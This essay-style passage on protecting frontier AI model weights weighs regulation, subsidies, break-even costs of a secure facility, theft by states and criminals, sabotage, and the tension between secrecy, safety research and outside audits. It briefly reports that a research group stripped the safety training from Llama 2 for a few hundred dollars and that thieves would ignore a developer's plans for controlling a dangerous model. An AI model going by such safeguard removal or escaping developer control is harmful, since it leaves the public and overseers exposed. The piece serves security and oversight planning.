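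Regulation could stop careless companies from undercutting careful ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests first requiring companies to tell the government how they protect their models, then making the rules stricter as the risks grow. Disclosure is cheap and could begin soon. But rules that become strict only when models are dangerous would, like capability thresholds, leave too little time for the slow work, unless they also require companies to begin it early.

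In her 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart proposed rewarding secure developers with cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations. Developers may value speed more than cheap power, since the Carnegie Endowment finds that how soon a data centre can start operating matters more than energy costs and tax incentives. By its estimate, getting a 100-megawatt site running a year earlier would be worth about as much as the secure hall in the example costs. Connecting secure sites to the grid faster could therefore be a strong incentive for little public money, although other customers might have to wait longer.

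Other help would cost even less. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, recommends a lead federal agency for AI security, regular government guidance and quick warnings about foreign operations. These would help companies at every security level, but they wouldn't cover the cost of a building.

Public money would probably do the most good in pilots and in research on tamper-resistant chips, because every developer could use the results. The government could then require all leading developers to make the same basic preparations, so that none gained by skipping them.

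### Whether the protection would work and last

Some of the experts RAND interviewed doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If they are right, SL5 may be unachievable. But a measure can be worth buying even if it often fails. If the hall prevented only a tenth of the loss instead of half, the break-even chance would rise from 5 to 25 per cent for the hall and from 1 to 5 per cent for the pilot.

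Attackers have limited resources too. Ladish thinks the most advanced states can break into almost any target, but the expense forces them to choose carefully. Finding a previously unknown software flaw can cost millions of dollars, and using it risks revealing it to defenders, who can then fix it. Each extra layer of security makes an attack more expensive and may stop less capable attackers altogether. Stopping them matters because a criminal group might sell a stolen model to anyone, while a state might at least guard it from terrorists.

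False confidence is a more serious problem, because a company that wrongly believes it has reached SL5 might train or keep a model it would otherwise consider too risky. Ladish argues that only state-level attackers can provide a realistic test, because the testers companies normally hire are less skilled and can't legally do things such as planting spies. Government testing therefore seems essential to any claim of SL5.

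Waiting for security to get cheaper, as it already has for software that AI can verify, makes sense only if the saving exceeds the expected loss from the delay. If the cost of the hall falls by 20 per cent a year, waiting one year saves $100 million but leaves one year without a hall that would otherwise have been ready. With $10 billion of preventable loss, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance that the need arises in that year is below 1 per cent. Buildings also seem unlikely to get cheaper that quickly.

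Designs may also be out of date by the time anyone needs them. Thiergart and colleagues expect to refine their draft significantly. If there is a one in four chance that the hall will be useless, its break-even chance rises only from 5 to about 6.7 per cent, which gives little reason to wait. A developer can also start with the parts that would remain useful under almost any design, such as land, a separate power supply and trained investigators.

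Shah and colleagues assume that general AI capabilities won't jump suddenly without a large increase in computing power or research effort, so developers can plan for the next few generations of AI and leave more distant ones until later. Planning this way seems reasonable for buildings but riskier for a chip designed around one type of model.

### Whether theft matters if rivals are months behind

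Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only months behind the best closed ones, so a thief might gain little by stealing a model that will soon have a free equivalent. This is a good argument against spending heavily to protect models that customers already use. It also lowers the loss in the calculation, and halving the loss doubles the break-even chance.

However, the most valuable targets are unreleased models. The Cipher Brief argues that their theft is the greatest risk, and cites estimates from early 2025 that Chinese AI was seven to ten months behind American AI. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every 3.6 months. If that pace continues, it will grow about four- to sevenfold in seven to ten months. In discussing national defence, *Sovereign by necessity* argues that a determined state can always build last year's model,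 but that this model lags behind what its adversaries may be using.

A short lead could matter even more once AI does most AI research. But if several rivals reach that point within weeks of each other, preventing one theft won't keep the technology scarce for long.

Sabotage would still be a danger in that case. In *Security*, Thiergart argues that two evenly matched countries would have a much stronger incentive to disrupt each other's work once AI research began to accelerate. A developer that lost even a few weeks might never catch up. So the objection is much weaker against measures that also prevent tampering, such as using trusted suppliers and controlling incoming data, than against capping outgoing data.

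### Safety research and outside scrutiny

Strict security can hinder AI safety researchers, who often need to experiment on the newest models. Thiergart said in her talk that the extreme compartmentalisation common in secret US government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much to be practical, and she listed as an open question whether models could be run at all under SL5.

Theft would also undermine safety work. Ladish says his research group removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 model for a few hundred dollars. A thief could do the same to a stolen model, and probably wouldn't follow the developer's plans for controlling it if it proved dangerous.

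Starting early reduces the conflict, because researchers can keep their normal access while engineers build secure tools. Shah and colleagues recommend interfaces that the security team can harden and that support ordinary model development without giving each person direct access to the weights. Safety researchers should help choose those interfaces, since a tool that works for product engineers may not let anyone study a model's reasoning. Some slowdown will remain after the developer switches to SL5, so it makes sense to reserve that level for models whose theft would be worse than the delay.

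The most troubling objection is that tight secrecy could let a few people control an extremely powerful technology without anyone else knowing. Harris and Harris support a secure national project but warn that traditional checks and balances weren't designed for AI far more capable than people. They want safeguards comparable to the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group could use such a system unchecked. Ladish, who favours heavy government involvement, also worries about a government having exclusive control of the technology.

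But a company can keep its weights and methods secret while still publishing test results, reporting incidents and giving independent inspectors access. The Cipher Brief warns that, under the current arrangement, foreign hackers could end up knowing more about unreleased American models than US officials do.

Good security can limit even the people in charge. For highly automated AI research, Anthropic recommends industry-wide controls that would restrict all employees, including a company's chief executive, from using models in forbidden ways. Requiring two people to approve sensitive operations can have the same effect if the second person is free to refuse.

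These protections work only if someone outside the company can check them. *AI Security Priorities* suggests independent audits, perhaps through a joint government and industry board. The auditors would need vetting, technical training and a legal right to enter the most restricted areas, all of which take time to arrange. A developer planning a secure building should therefore plan for auditors at the same time. Managers used to working unobserved may also resist letting them in later.
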